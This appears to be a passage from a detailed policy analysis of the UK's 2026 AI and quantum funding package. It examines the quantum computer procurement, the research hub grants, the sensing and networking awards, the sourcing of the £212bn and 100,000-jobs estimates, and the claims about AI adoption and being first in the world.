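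The government can reply that it has no obligation to buy and no fixed date for buying, and that the development contracts will show whether the machines are good enough. These terms guard well against wasting the money, but they weaken the case for making the promise, because investors can rely less on an order that the government can easily abandon.

A published standard would reduce this conflict. The government could promise, for example, to pay a stated price for the first two machines to complete a billion operations in independent tests by the end of 2033. Companies would know what they had to achieve, and taxpayers would pay nothing for a machine that failed. Choosing the test is difficult, though. A test set today might favour one design or reward a calculation that nobody needs. Late 2028 would be a good time to set the standard, because the government will have results from the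 testbeds by then.

### Foreign-owned winners

UKRI invited companies "from across the globe" to take part, and at least three of the eleven winners, Diraq, Infleqtion and Quantinuum, are foreign companies with British operations. The business department called all eleven "UK-based", which is accurate but leaves out who owns them.

PostQuantum's commentary on the March announcement argued that real independence requires the ability to build quantum hardware in Britain, which installing foreign machines wouldn't provide. It suggested judging ProQure by which firms won contracts. A foreign parent company could move later production abroad, and its government might restrict what it can export or share.

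The rules partly address this concern. Firms must do most of the work in the UK, develop suppliers there and be free to use the results there. They must also show they can operate and maintain a complete system in the UK. Quantinuum employs more than 200 people in London, Cambridge and Oxford, and its two partners are British. Money for Quantinuum can therefore support British engineers and suppliers, even if most of the profit from later sales goes elsewhere.

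Excluding foreign firms would leave the government with fewer designs to compare, and it might end up buying a worse computer. Exclusion also wouldn't guarantee that the supplier stayed British, since a company can change hands after it wins a contract. Oxford Ionics, which built a testbed for the NQCC, now belongs to the American company IonQ.

Allowing foreign firms into phase 1 is reasonable because the awards are small and the government learns how British machines compare with foreign ones. The purchase matters more, because the UK could depend on the supplier for repairs, software and upgrades for many years. The government could require the seller to keep key staff and spare parts in the UK, and to license the software to another operator if it leaves. It would need to publish these conditions before phase 2 so that companies can consider them when deciding where to build factories.

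## What goes to researchers and to the rest of quantum technology

The five quantum research hubs get £13.8m, about 0.7% of the quantum funding of up to £2bn, or 0.55% of the £2.5bn for AI and quantum together. Researchers in healthcare, clean energy and national security have no dedicated fund. The main sensing and networking awards announced since March have gone to companies, the largest being £50m for six sensing firms in October 2026.

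### The £13.8m for the hubs

The £13.8m is for the hubs. The science department announced it in a bullet in *UK's "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*, and the same sentence promised that researchers working on healthcare, clean energy and national security would be "among the first to get access" to the technology. This makes the money easy to misread as a fund for those three fields. The promise of access came with no money, and none of the hubs specialises in clean energy.

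UKRI has much larger budgets for these fields, separate from its quantum money. techUK's *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy* lists £1.5bn for life sciences, £1.2bn for clean energy and £555m for defence and security. A team developing an ordinary cancer drug or a wind turbine would look to those budgets for funding and would gain nothing from the £13.8m.

If the hubs shared the money equally, each would get:

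£13.8m ÷ 5 = £2.76m

UKRI is instead awarding the money in stages through the Accelerating Capability Fund (ACF), which Dominic O'Brien, director of the computing hub, welcomed in the March release. Q-BIOMED, the health hub, describes the fund as flexible money for forming partnerships, building technical skills and equipment, and responding quickly to new opportunities. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds university research in those subjects, will make the awards in several competitive rounds over four financial years.

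EPSRC doesn't appear to have published the scoring rules or a list of awards, but two hubs have announced their own.

| Hub | Led by | Subject | Existing funding | Extra money announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCI3 | Oxford | Computing | About £20m | Not published |
| Q-BIOMED | University College London (UCL) and Cambridge | Health | Not clear | £902,000 for this year |
| QEPNT | Glasgow | Navigation and timing | £21.9m | £1.2m |
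| IQN | Heriot-Watt | Networks | Over £42m, including industry contributions | Not published |
| QuSIT | Birmingham | Sensing, imaging and timing | Not clear | Not published |

The two known awards total £2.1m, about 15% of the £13.8m. If the other three hubs got similar amounts, the first round would total about £5.3m, leaving £8.5m for later. University of Glasgow's *QEPNT wins £1.2M funding boost as part of UK’s ‘Quantum Leap’* (2026) gives no period for QEPNT's award. If the £1.2m covers all four years, it is less than half of an equal share of the £13.8m. The university published the figure on the day of the launch, so EPSRC must have settled that award beforehand.

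The size of the existing grants is also unclear. UKRI's *Five hubs launched to ensure the UK benefits from quantum future* reports that public funders put £106m into the five hubs, an average of £21.2m each. It also lists support from universities and partners for each hub, but those figures are difficult to use because they total £114m, while UKRI puts partners' contributions at a little over £54m. UKRI lists £21.9m as outside support for QEPNT, but Fitzgibbon (2024), in *Glasgow spearheads quantum research into resilient Position, Navigation and Timing*, reported the same amount as the hub's own funding over five years. Fitzgibbon's reading is more plausible because £21.9m is so close to the average, as is the £20m in Keble College's *Keble Fellow PI for £20M Quantum Computing Research Hub* (2024).

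The University of Birmingham's *UK Quantum Technology Hub in Sensing, Imaging and Timing (QuSIT)* gives the hub's grant end date as 30 November 2029, four months before the last financial year of the Accelerating Capability Fund ends. Unless UKRI extends the hub, QuSIT will have to finish any final-round projects early.

### What the hubs do with the money

QCI3 works on better quantum hardware, ways to link small machines into larger ones, and algorithms to test them. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford quantum hub to tackle key challenges in quantum technologies* reports that the hub has more than 50 senior researchers at 18 institutions and about 30 industry partners, which have pledged £9.9m. O'Brien expects the extra money to pay for more research collaborations, possibly including some with start-ups.

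QEPNT develops clocks and navigation systems that work without satellites. One aim is to let submarines operate for months without surfacing to check their position. QEPNT's £1.2m is for industry partnerships, entrepreneurial activity and British supply chains, so a large part of it may be spent on putting existing research into practical use.

IQN studies how to connect quantum computers and send secure messages between them. Heriot-Watt University's *New UK Quantum Hub launches to pioneer secure networks* lists 12 other universities in the hub. QuSIT builds sensors that can find buried pipes, gas leaks or signs of disease, and its researchers have set up 14 companies. The University of Birmingham's *Applied quantum* names the British Geological Survey and the National Physical Laboratory among QuSIT's partners. The directors of both hubs welcomed the March money without naming any projects.

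Q-BIOMED has given much more detail. The hub, which brings together six universities and 35 partners according to Q-BIOMED's *Mobility Fellowships*, is splitting its £902,000 between six projects, an average of about £150,000 each:

- a survey of where quantum sensors could improve diagnosis and treatment, with the health partnership UCLPartners
- measurements of a reactive form of oxygen that matters in laser medicine, with Glasgow
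- brain sensors for studying sleep, with Sussex
- sharper brain images from powerful MRI scanners, with Cambridge
- tests that look for several signs of disease in one sample, also with Glasgow
- sensors that work inside laboratory-grown tissue, with Oxford

The survey may be the best use of the money, because it will also identify areas where quantum sensors have no clear advantage over other methods. That could stop the hub from spending years on a device that hospitals don't need.

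The work on multiple tests builds on earlier research at Q-BIOMED, which used tiny diamond particles in lateral flow tests, the kind many people used at home for Covid-19. The diamonds improved the detection limit by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 compared with the usual gold particles. But only one type of diamond particle is readily usable, which makes it hard to tell several disease markers apart. The new project will try molecular particles that respond to different microwave frequencies, so that one test can look for several markers.

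### One project: brain scanners for epilepsy

The science department used wearable brain scanners for epilepsy as an example in March. Most of their funding comes from elsewhere, which shows how little of a medical device's development the £13.8m could cover.

Active brain cells produce magnetic fields hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. Older scanners detect them with superconducting sensors, which need extreme cooling and sit in a large fixed helmet, so the patient has to keep still. That is difficult for a young child or someone having a seizure. The newer scanners use optically pumped magnetometers. Each sensor contains a small container of atomic vapour, and a laser lines up the atoms' magnetic directions. A field from the brain disturbs that alignment and changes how much of the laser's light reaches a detector. These sensors don't need extreme cooling, so they can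 sit close to the scalp in a light helmet that moves with the head.

The University of Nottingham did much of the early research on the scanner, and the company Cerca Magnetics grew out of that work. UKRI reported in 2024 that the scanner could measure brain activity while a person stood or walked. In November 2025, four months before the March package, Innovate UK gave Cerca £1.49m to design a version for diagnosing epilepsy. The UK government's *Government support to get quantum to work faster* lists this as one of 14 awards.

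Q-BIOMED's new project with Sussex is at a much earlier stage. The researchers will test whether one to three magnetometers can pick up brain signals during sleep. A system with so few sensors would be cheaper than a full helmet and perhaps easier to use overnight. The team intends the project first as a proof of concept, and names Alzheimer's and Parkinson's among the diseases it might study later. Q-BIOMED reports that, in a separate study, Umesh Vivekananda at UCL will combine magnetic brain sensing with machine learning to detect the stages of natural sleep and how epilepsy affects them. The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding that study.

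A hospital would still need evidence that the scanner improves treatment. Innovate UK's competition for getting quantum sensors into use could help pay for this, as it has a healthcare theme and funds trials in realistic settings. By that stage the scanner would have received money from at least three public funders. A £150,000 grant from the Accelerating Capability Fund would be about a tenth of Cerca's single award.

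### How researchers get time on a quantum computer

The government promised that researchers would be "among the first" to get access but did not set out a process. For now, university researchers mostly apply to the National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC), whose access scheme predates the March announcement. The scheme's published terms don't give priority to healthcare, energy or security.

Under NQCC's *SparQ Access for academia*, researchers at UK universities can apply for time on commercial quantum computers over the internet. The centre reviews applications each quarter, and initial access normally lasts three months. The machines come from nine companies: IBM, Quantinuum, IonQ, Rigetti, Pasqal, QuEra, IQM, AQT and D-Wave. Researchers can also use simulators, which are ordinary computers that imitate small quantum ones, to find mistakes in a program before running it on a real machine.

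For example, a chemist who wants to test a program for modelling battery materials can apply by 31 December 2026. The NQCC will reply in mid-January, and successful applicants can use the machines from 1 February to 30 April 2027. Those who miss the deadline can apply by 28 February for the period from 30 April to 30 July.

This is useful, but the machines are commercial products that researchers in other countries can also rent, so it isn't early access to the world's most powerful technology. All the IBM machines on the list are in the United States or Germany, and Infleqtion's 100-qubit computer at Harwell isn't on it.

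NQCC's *SparQ Access* (2025) also invites universities and funding councils to apply for a block of time to run a programme of their own, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. This would suit a university that wanted to train 30 researchers together, since they wouldn't each have to apply.

UKRI has offered £11.425m through EPSRC for quantum computing projects that must start by 1 February 2027. Each project can cost up to £2,856,250, of which EPSRC pays 80%, or £2.285m, so the budget covers five projects of the maximum size. NQCC may also give the winners time on its testbeds and other hardware, and help from its technical staff. A later competition, UKRI's *Integration of AI/HPC with quantum computing*, will fund work on combining quantum computers with conventional computing. EPSRC will pay up to £3m per project, and the projects will start on 1 June 2027.

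More advanced machines should follow from ProQure, whose firms must open their testbeds to outside experts before July 2028. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced in December that one of these testbeds, ORCA's, would connect to the UK's supercomputer network for researchers, businesses and government. Neither the department nor UKRI seems to have decided who will get first access to the large computers that the government may buy after 2030.

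The hubs may not benefit much from early access. QCI3 needs quantum computers for its research, and IQN aims to connect them. The other three mainly build sensors and clocks for uses such as brain scanning and submarine navigation, and a faster quantum computer wouldn't help much with those.

### Sensing and navigation

Several bodies distribute the remaining quantum money outside computing, through funding lines that partly overlap. This is how far each line had progressed by early December 2026.

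| Line | Who distributes it | How | Awards so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and navigation, £205m | Mainly Innovate UK, it seems | Several competitions | £50m for six firms |
| Networking, £125m | UKRI | A competition for commercial networks | A contract for Toshiba Europe, amount not reported |
| Infrastructure, £90m | UKRI | Not stated | None identified |
| Commercialisation skills centre, £12m | EPSRC | One grant of up to £11.3m | No winner identified |
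| Quantum Software Lab and NQCC, £20m | UKRI | Apparently without a competition | £20m, division not published |

Sensing has made the most progress. Indaco reported on 22 October, in *Physics spin-out receives government boost*, that six British businesses would share £50m to turn tested ideas into products. Quantum Fabrix, a University of Oxford spin-out, gets £6.8m, which leaves an average of £8.6m for each of the other five.

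The government has increased its support for Quantum Fabrix in stages. In November 2025 the company received £705,509, one of the smaller of the 14 awards, to develop a compact atomic clock for harsh conditions. The project then moved to a second phase with £6.8m, almost ten times as much. This is a sensible way to fund uncertain technology, because the government risks a small sum before a large one. It isn't clear whether the other five firms also came from the first group of 14.

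Quantum spending is hard to divide neatly by technology, because the same vacuum chamber can hold the atoms for a clock or for a computer. The company's award is part of a sensing programme, but the company makes hardware for quantum computing and networking. It will use the £6.8m to develop atom sources and vacuum systems for data centres and spacecraft.

Innovate UK has run at least two other competitions in this area. One, *Accelerating adoption of quantum enabled sensing and PNT* (position, navigation and timing), offered up to £14.3m between August and September 2026 in grants of £1m to £3m, enough for between four and 14 projects. One theme is healthcare, another is navigation and timing, and a third includes transport, telecoms, energy and defence. The competition is slightly larger than the four-year fund for the hubs, and its themes include all three of the fields that the March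 release linked to the £13.8m. Teams can use the money to try a device in a partner hospital, for example.

Innovate UK's *Scaling Supply Chains for Quantum Enabled Sensing and PNT* offered up to £32.8m to manufacturers and their suppliers. A firm that builds quantum clocks, for example, may be unable to grow because the small company that supplies its lasers can make only ten a month. The competition pays such firms to solve the problem together. The winners of the two competitions don't seem to have been announced yet.

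If all of this comes from the £205m, the government has awarded or offered almost half of it:

£50m + £14.3m + £32.8m = £97.1m, or 47%

The supply chain money is the least certain part and could belong to an earlier budget, because Innovate UK described it as coming from the science department, while the adoption money comes from UKRI. Without the supply chain money, the share is 31%. The 14 awards from November 2025 don't count because they predate the four years the package covers.

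### Networking

In November 2026, Telecompaper's *Toshiba wins UKRI commercial quantum networking contract* reported that Toshiba Europe had won a UKRI contract through the Enabling Commercial Quantum Networking competition. The company will build and evaluate prototypes for long-distance links and for networks with many users.

Both are difficult because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly, which is also why quantum links are secure. Quantum links therefore can't use the amplifiers that strengthen a fading signal in ordinary optical cables, and most of the light particles are lost over a few hundred kilometres. Adding users is also costly if every pair needs its own link. A bank with 50 branches would need 1,225 links to connect each branch directly to every other, but far fewer if the branches could share a network.

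The report doesn't include the value of Toshiba's contract, so readers can't tell how much of the £125m is left. UKRI also hasn't linked the contract to the March figure, though the purpose and timing fit. The IQN hub does earlier-stage research in the same field with its own grant.

### Infrastructure

The £90m for infrastructure is the hardest item to trace. It may include the new £51.2m National Cryogenics Facility, which would leave £38.8m for other infrastructure.

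One other lead is a notice of planned contracts from May 2025, in which DSIT (2025) described a programme to build facilities where companies can test quantum products and prove how well they work. The planned dates, 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030, cover the same four financial years as the research money in the package. The department expected to invite bids in March 2026 but gave no value. Such a notice doesn't commit the government to buying anything.

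Frances Saunders of the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the £90m in March but warned that the funding would "need to be targeted and sustained" to make a real difference and attract private investment. The government doesn't seem to have replied directly. The cryogenics laboratory is at least a targeted investment, because a small company can't easily afford its own facility for extreme cooling.

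It is harder to argue that the money is sustained. The £90m averages £22.5m a year and stops in March 2030. A laboratory that opened in 2029 would have only a year of that funding left to pay for technicians, repairs and helium. A list of the facilities, with a running budget for each, would properly answer Saunders and show whether the cryogenics laboratory counts towards the £90m.

### Skills and the Edinburgh software lab

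The £12m for commercialisation skills will pay for a single national centre. EPSRC offered a grant of up to £11.3m in UKRI's *Centre for Quantum Commercialisation Skills* and didn't explain the £0.7m difference. Universities had to apply by 14 July 2026, and the winner had to start on 1 December. In mid-November the website Good News For The UK (2026), summarising a UKRI article in *UK marks a decade of quantum investment with new funding for commercialisation*, described the centre as still "being established". The host university doesn't appear to have been announced.

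The centre will run free courses, arrange placements between universities and companies, and give researchers small grants to find out whether their inventions have a market. A physicist with a new magnetic sensor might spend three months talking to hospitals and rail companies, then present the findings to an expert panel. The panel could recommend starting a company, licensing the idea or doing more research. The grant can't pay for PhD studentships, patent applications or equipment costing more than £25,000. If the centre starts on time, its four years will end on 30 November 2030, so the last eight months will need money from the next Spending Review period.

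The Quantum Software Lab in Edinburgh, which works on software for quantum computers, shares £20m with NQCC for testing and comparing machines. UKRI has not published how they will divide the money. Some of the lab's researchers also belong to the QCI3 and IQN hubs, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Academics from Quantum Software Lab involved in two out of five*.

Elham Kashefi leads the lab and is also NQCC's chief scientist. In March, Kashefi described a plan for researchers, hardware companies and customers to work together every day on the national testbeds, so that software needs would influence the design of the machines. This should help companies build more useful computers, but it is in tension with the lab's other task of judging those computers independently. NQCC's partnerships with ProQure firms raise the same difficulty. Because Kashefi has a senior role at both organisations,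 neither provides a fully separate check on the other. The lab could reduce the problem by having different staff work with the companies and judge their computers.

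## Testing the claims made for the package

Ministers made three claims in March 2026: that the UK would have the fastest AI adoption in the G7, that quantum computing could add £212bn to the economy, and that no other country had made such a commitment to quantum computers. Almost none of the £2.5bn pays anyone to adopt AI. The £212bn figure comes from a study that two quantum computer makers paid for, and is an estimate for quantum computing in general, not for this spending. The UK was first only in a narrow sense, because France and Australia had made comparable commitments two years earlier.

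### "The fastest AI adoption in the G7"

In the Mais lecture, Reeves said the government wanted Britain to achieve "the fastest rate of AI adoption" in the G7 (the US, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Italy and the UK). The Treasury's release, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, turned this aim into a prediction that the UK "will see the fastest adoption of AI in the G7". The same sentence then mentioned the £2.5bn, so readers would naturally assume the money was for adoption.

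The lecture doesn't support that reading. Reeves divided the government's AI strategy into four parts (computing capacity, competing where British firms are strong, adoption, and skills) and put both the £500m for AI companies and the quantum purchase under competing. Under adoption, she listed a strategy for AI in science, funding in AI Growth Zones in North Wales and Lanarkshire, the use of AI in public services, and a summit for business leaders. The Treasury counted none of these adoption measures in the £2.5bn.

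Investing in AI suppliers is different from helping businesses to use AI. An accountancy firm in Leeds that wants AI to process invoices may need to train its staff, tidy its records and pay for software. It gets no help with these when the Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in a chip designer. Better British chips might eventually make AI cheaper, but the chip designer's customers in Germany and Japan would benefit too, and the Leeds firm can already buy American software. The closest the package comes to funding adoption is probably the fund's £100m competition for AI in public services.

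### The £200m adoption package of June 2026

Money for adoption came three months later, at London Tech Week. *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (Stan, 2026) reported a £200m adoption package alongside the £1.1bn AI Hardware Plan. *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (Computer Weekly, 2026) described the £200m as a fund to train businesses and help them adopt AI and use it more widely.

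The £200m is separate from the March package and equal to 8% of it. It may not be new money, because the £260m or so that seems to be left from the 2025 Spending Review's £2bn for AI would cover it. In her lecture, Reeves mentioned an ambition to train as many as ten million workers in AI. Spending all £200m on that would provide only £20 for each of ten million workers.

On 9 June, Reeves repeated the G7 aim in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* and explained that "adoption is where the biggest gains lie". This is a reasonable view for a country that makes little of the world's AI but has many businesses that could use it. Reeves named the main barriers as poor access to data, uncertainty about regulation and difficulty bringing products to market. Some of the remedies cost little, such as a new advisory service that would bring regulators together to explain how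 existing rules apply to AI, starting with legal services.

The government also published AI adoption plans for individual industries, which the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) presents as independent recommendations. They could help a business that doesn't know where to start, but as recommendations they don't commit the government to any spending.

Healey gave more weight to security in October. HM Treasury listed £415m for protection against biological and cyber threats and for the AI Security Institute. Healey also promised an approach to AI that "doesn't leave workers behind", which may be a better test for most workers than being the fastest in the G7.

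### What the adoption figures show

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now runs an official survey of AI use and published the second one, *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), on 29 October. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports what is presumably the survey's main result, that 32% of businesses use AI, up from 16% a year earlier.

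Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported a survey by Intuit, the US maker of QuickBooks accounting software, in which 88% of British small businesses said they use AI regularly.

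| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | UK businesses | 32% | 16% a year earlier |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | 69% | Not comparable |
| Intuit | British small businesses | 88%, regularly | 68% in October 2025 |

Intuit's figure is the highest of the three, although it should be the lowest because regular use is a stricter test than any use. This suggests that the surveys reached very different kinds of business or asked about AI in different ways. For example, a software company's survey may attract businesses that already do most of their work on a computer. The official figure is the safest of the three for describing British business as a whole.

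None of them shows which G7 country is fastest. Intuit found that British small businesses had overtaken American ones for the first time. This is the best evidence for the government's claim, but it covers only small firms in two countries. Yotzov and colleagues asked firms in three G7 countries the same questions, but the 69% figure also includes Australia. There don't appear to be directly comparable 2026 figures for all seven countries.

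The government also hasn't said whether "fastest" means the fastest growth in adoption or the highest level of adoption. A country where adoption rises from 16% to 32% is growing faster than one where it rises from 40% to 50%, but it is still well behind. The UK may already be doing well on growth, but it would need to pass the US to have the highest level.

The day after the lecture, Sophie Hale of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, argued in *Growth Mais-day* (Hale, 2026) that the aim was "neither clear" nor realistic, given how far ahead the US started. She pointed out that British business investment in software had recently grown at half the American rate. The later survey results make the aim look somewhat less unrealistic than it did in March, but no clearer.

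Even a good result would not be evidence that the package had worked. The official survey came out seven months after the lecture, when the Sovereign AI Fund had invested in only a handful of companies. British businesses mostly adopted AI because the products had improved and their competitors were using them.

The share of firms using AI is also a weak guide to the growth that Reeves wanted from it. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The government could base a more useful target on the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which also covers how often firms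 use AI, how many of their staff use it and how it affects their costs.

### Where the £212bn comes from

The Treasury wrote, without giving a source, that quantum technology "could create more than 100,000 UK jobs" and generate £212bn of economic impact over two decades. Kendall told Parliament that the figures came from the consultancy Oxford Economics, but she presented the £212bn as an upper limit, saying productivity could rise by "up to 7%" by 2045 and deliver "up to £212 billion".

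Neither mentioned who had paid for the work. IBM and Oxford Quantum Circuits, which both make quantum computers, commissioned Oxford Economics' *Ensuring that the UK can capture the benefits of quantum computing* (2025). The study concluded that the UK government needed to give the industry more support. Gerald Mullally, who runs Oxford Quantum Circuits, promoted the study in February 2025 and then praised the government's plan in the Treasury's March release, which also included the £212bn figure. A commissioned study can still be sound, but the sponsors of this one stood to gain from a large figure, and ministers should have told Parliament about that interest.

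The consultancy modelled two cases, which differ in when quantum computers first become useful to business. IBM's *Oxford Economics Report* (2025) gives the results:

| Year | Useful from 2035 | Useful from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1%, £23bn | 5%, £95bn |
| 2040 | 4%, £98bn | 8%, £200bn |
| 2045 | 7%, £212bn | 8%, £239bn |
| 2050 | 8%, £284bn | 8%, £285bn |

*Each cell gives the increase in productivity and its equivalent in GDP.*

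To their credit, ministers used the 2045 figure from the slower case, which roughly matches the national milestone of a machine that can complete a billion operations by 2033. But the estimate depends on someone building such machines and on businesses finding profitable uses for them soon afterwards. If useful machines arrived only in 2045, most of the £212bn estimated for that year would disappear.

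### An annual figure, not a total

The Treasury's phrase "over the next two decades" makes £212bn sound like the sum of 20 years of gains. It is almost certainly the gain in the single year 2045. British GDP is about £3tn a year, so:

7% × £3tn = £210bn

The table also suggests that the figures are not running totals. If they were, the economy would gain only £72bn in the five years after 2045 (284 − 212), or about £14bn a year, which is far too little for a productivity increase of 7% to 8%.

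The Treasury therefore made the estimate sound smaller than it is. If the gain rose steadily between the years in the table, the total from 2035 to 2045 would be about £1.2tn. Comparing the £212bn with the £2bn for quantum would set one year's output against several years of public spending.

The figures also appear to be gross. The published summaries give the extra output from higher productivity but don't subtract public spending or what businesses would pay for computing time, new software and specialist staff. A net figure would be lower, by an amount that depends partly on what a useful quantum computer will cost to run in 2045, which nobody yet knows.

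### What the package could change

People would most commonly misuse the estimate by treating the £212bn as a return on the £2bn. Oxford Economics compared a Britain that uses quantum computers with one that doesn't. To judge the package, the government would need to compare Britain with and without it, because British drug companies could rent quantum computers from IBM even if the package didn't exist.

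The difference matters because nearly all the expected gain goes to users. IBM reports that the quantum computing industry would contribute between £1.7bn and £3.8bn to the economy in 2045, which is less than 2% of £212bn. The study's largest forecast gains are in electrical manufacturing and pharmaceuticals, where productivity would eventually be 54% higher than without quantum computing. A pharmaceutical company in Cambridge would gain about as much from an American machine as from a British one, provided it could get time on it.

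The government's best reply is that speed is valuable, because the gain in 2040 is £102bn higher if useful machines arrive in 2029 rather than 2035. Bringing them forward by even a few months would repay £2bn many times over. But the worldwide industry will mostly determine when they arrive, and the government plans to make its purchase after 2030, too late for the 2029 case. The package is more likely to affect how soon British businesses learn to use the machines, an effect the study doesn't quantify.

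### The 100,000 jobs

The jobs figure seems to come from a different, more optimistic part of the study. The closest match is a projection that the quantum industry could support up to 126,100 jobs in 2045 "in the most optimistic scenario", which would be 121,000 more than the 5,100 it supported in 2023.

Only 24% of the jobs would be in the industry itself:

24% × 126,100 = 30,300

The rest would be at suppliers or at businesses such as shops and restaurants where quantum workers spend their wages. Economists often count jobs this way, but it gives a gross figure. An engineer who leaves an aerospace company for a quantum one fills a new quantum job without adding to national employment, and a café near the new laboratory may take customers from another café.

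In the pessimistic scenario, the industry's output in 2045 is less than half as large. If jobs fell in proportion, the total would be:

126,100 × 1.7 ÷ 3.8 = 56,400

That would include about 13,500 jobs in the industry itself. Kendall's "100,000 new jobs" is therefore close to the top of the range, while the £212bn comes from the slower of two scenarios for the whole economy. Putting the two figures in one sentence suggests that both belong to the same scenario.

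### A much lower official estimate

The government already had a much lower estimate when it made the announcement. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, had paid for PwC's *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK* (2025). PwC expected quantum technology to add 0.08% to GDP by 2035 (roughly £2bn), with a range from 0.03% to 0.11%. In Oxford Economics' slower case, the gain for that year is 1% (£23bn), about 12 times as much.

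PwC interviewed executives at 504 businesses about what they planned to invest in 15 technologies. It then used academic research to estimate the effect on productivity and an economic model to work out how gains in one industry would spread to others. This method ties the result to businesses' plans, but it suits quantum computing badly because few executives plan to invest in a machine that doesn't yet exist. PwC also did the research in 2023, and its projections stop in 2035, just as the gains begin in Oxford Economics' slower case.

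PwC's result makes a slow start more likely, but it doesn't show that £212bn is wrong for 2045. It covers all quantum technology, including sensors, not just computers. PwC expected AI to add 2.98% by 2035, or £79.3bn, 37 times as much as quantum. A government that cared only about growth in the next ten years would have little reason to give quantum four times as much as AI in one package. The stronger reason for favouring quantum is that private investors already put billions into AI and are less willing to wait for returns from quantum.

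The government's AI action plan of January 2025 included another forecast, that AI could add £400bn by 2030. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reported that Narayan, answering an opposition MP's question in October 2026, confirmed that the figure came from a 2023 study that Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. The government's own central estimate is £120bn, less than a third as much, and Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain".

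Even the lower figure needs care, because Reeves and Narayan gave different dates for it. Reeves told the June summit that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, worth up to £140bn by 2035, and credited the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries. Narayan gave the same figures, but for 2030. An extra 1.3 points a year for ten years would raise output by about 14%, or roughly £400bn in an economy of £3tn, so at that rate £140bn fits 2030 much better than 2035. The government doesn't seem to have published a similar assessment of the £212bn.

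### "First country in the world"

The official claims differed slightly. The Treasury wrote that the UK was the first country "to commit to rolling out Quantum computers at scale". Kendall called the plan to buy and install large machines by the early 2030s "the first of its kind in the world", but ended by hoping that Britain would be "one of the first" to benefit. Reeves described the pledge as "firing the starting gun on a global race".

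By then the race was about two years old. Three foreign programmes began in 2024.

| | Start | Public money | What the government gets | How it narrows the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, PROQCIMA | March 2024 | Up to €500m | Two French-designed prototypes by 2032 | Five firms, then three, then two |
| Australia, PsiQuantum | April 2024 | A$940m | A stake in the company and a large machine in Brisbane | One firm, chosen at the start |
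| US, Quantum Benchmarking Initiative | July 2024 | Up to about $316m per firm | Independent tests of each firm's design | Three stages, each harder to pass |
| UK, quantum purchase | March 2026 | Up to £1bn | Large machines after 2030 | Two ProQure phases, then an open purchase |

PROQCIMA is the closest to the British plan. The French defence ministry signed agreements with five start-ups, each building a different kind of machine, and planned to drop two after about four years and another about four years later. ProQure is very similar but came later. The main differences are that France chose only French firms and aimed for prototypes, while the UK has admitted foreign firms and set aside separate money to buy finished machines.

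Australia made the firmer commitment to a single large computer. The national and Queensland governments agreed to put A$940m (then about £490m) into PsiQuantum through shares, grants and loans. PsiQuantum is based in California, but its founders had worked at the University of Bristol and Imperial College London. British ministers hope to prevent this kind of loss by promising to buy quantum computers. Australia took a bigger risk than the UK, though, because it has no second supplier if PsiQuantum's design fails.

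In the American programme, the US defence research agency DARPA pays companies to let its experts examine whether their designs could produce, by 2033, a machine worth more than it costs to run. It doesn't buy any computers. A company can receive up to $1m in the first stage, $15m in the second and $300m in the last. DARPA can therefore spend much more than ProQure on testing one company, and a good result would help that company sell to any government, including Britain's.

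The British claim depends on what "at scale" means. Australia committed first if it means one machine large enough to be useful, and France did if it means a staged programme to develop several national machines. The UK appears to have been the first to announce a budget specifically for buying several commercial-scale machines from suppliers it had not yet chosen, which could matter to companies looking for customers. But a maximum budget is a weaker commitment than a signed agreement, so "first to announce a plan to buy" would have been more accurate than "first to commit".

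### The government's reasoning and the Resolution Foundation's response

Reeves justified the package by arguing that the UK has had the sharpest slowdown in productivity growth in the G7 since the 2008 financial crisis, mainly because it invests too little. She blamed a "passive state" that left new industries to the market, and wanted the government to share their early risks and act as a first customer. In the lecture, she cited the internet, semiconductors and biotechnology as industries that businesses and governments had built together.

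The examples support a role for the state, but they are all successes. A fair test would also include the technologies that governments backed and that failed. ProQure's phases should at least limit the cost of a failure.

Hale welcomed the focus on growth and called the priorities sensible. Hale also identified the quantum purchase as the largest new policy in the innovation part of the lecture, which fits the finding that the purchase was the only new money in the package. Hale's main criticism was that the lecture's proposals didn't match its diagnosis. If low investment is the problem, the most direct response is to get businesses across the economy to invest more, but Hale found little new on that and nothing on tax.

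The size of the package supports this criticism. Reeves said the government was raising public investment by more than £120bn over the parliament. The £1.5bn for AI and quantum before April 2030 equals a little over 1% of that. It may be very important to a few dozen companies, but it can't have much effect on investment in a £3tn economy.

Hale also thought the government was trying to support too much at once, because the eight sectors in its industrial strategy make up more than a third of the economy. The quantum purchase partly addresses this criticism by committing a large sum to one technology in which Britain has many young companies. It does much less to address Hale's other concern, that new technology should reach ordinary businesses and regions beyond the South East. A manufacturer in Sunderland with outdated software would probably gain more from the £200m adoption package than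 from anything announced in March.

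## How firm the commitments are, and how to check what has been paid

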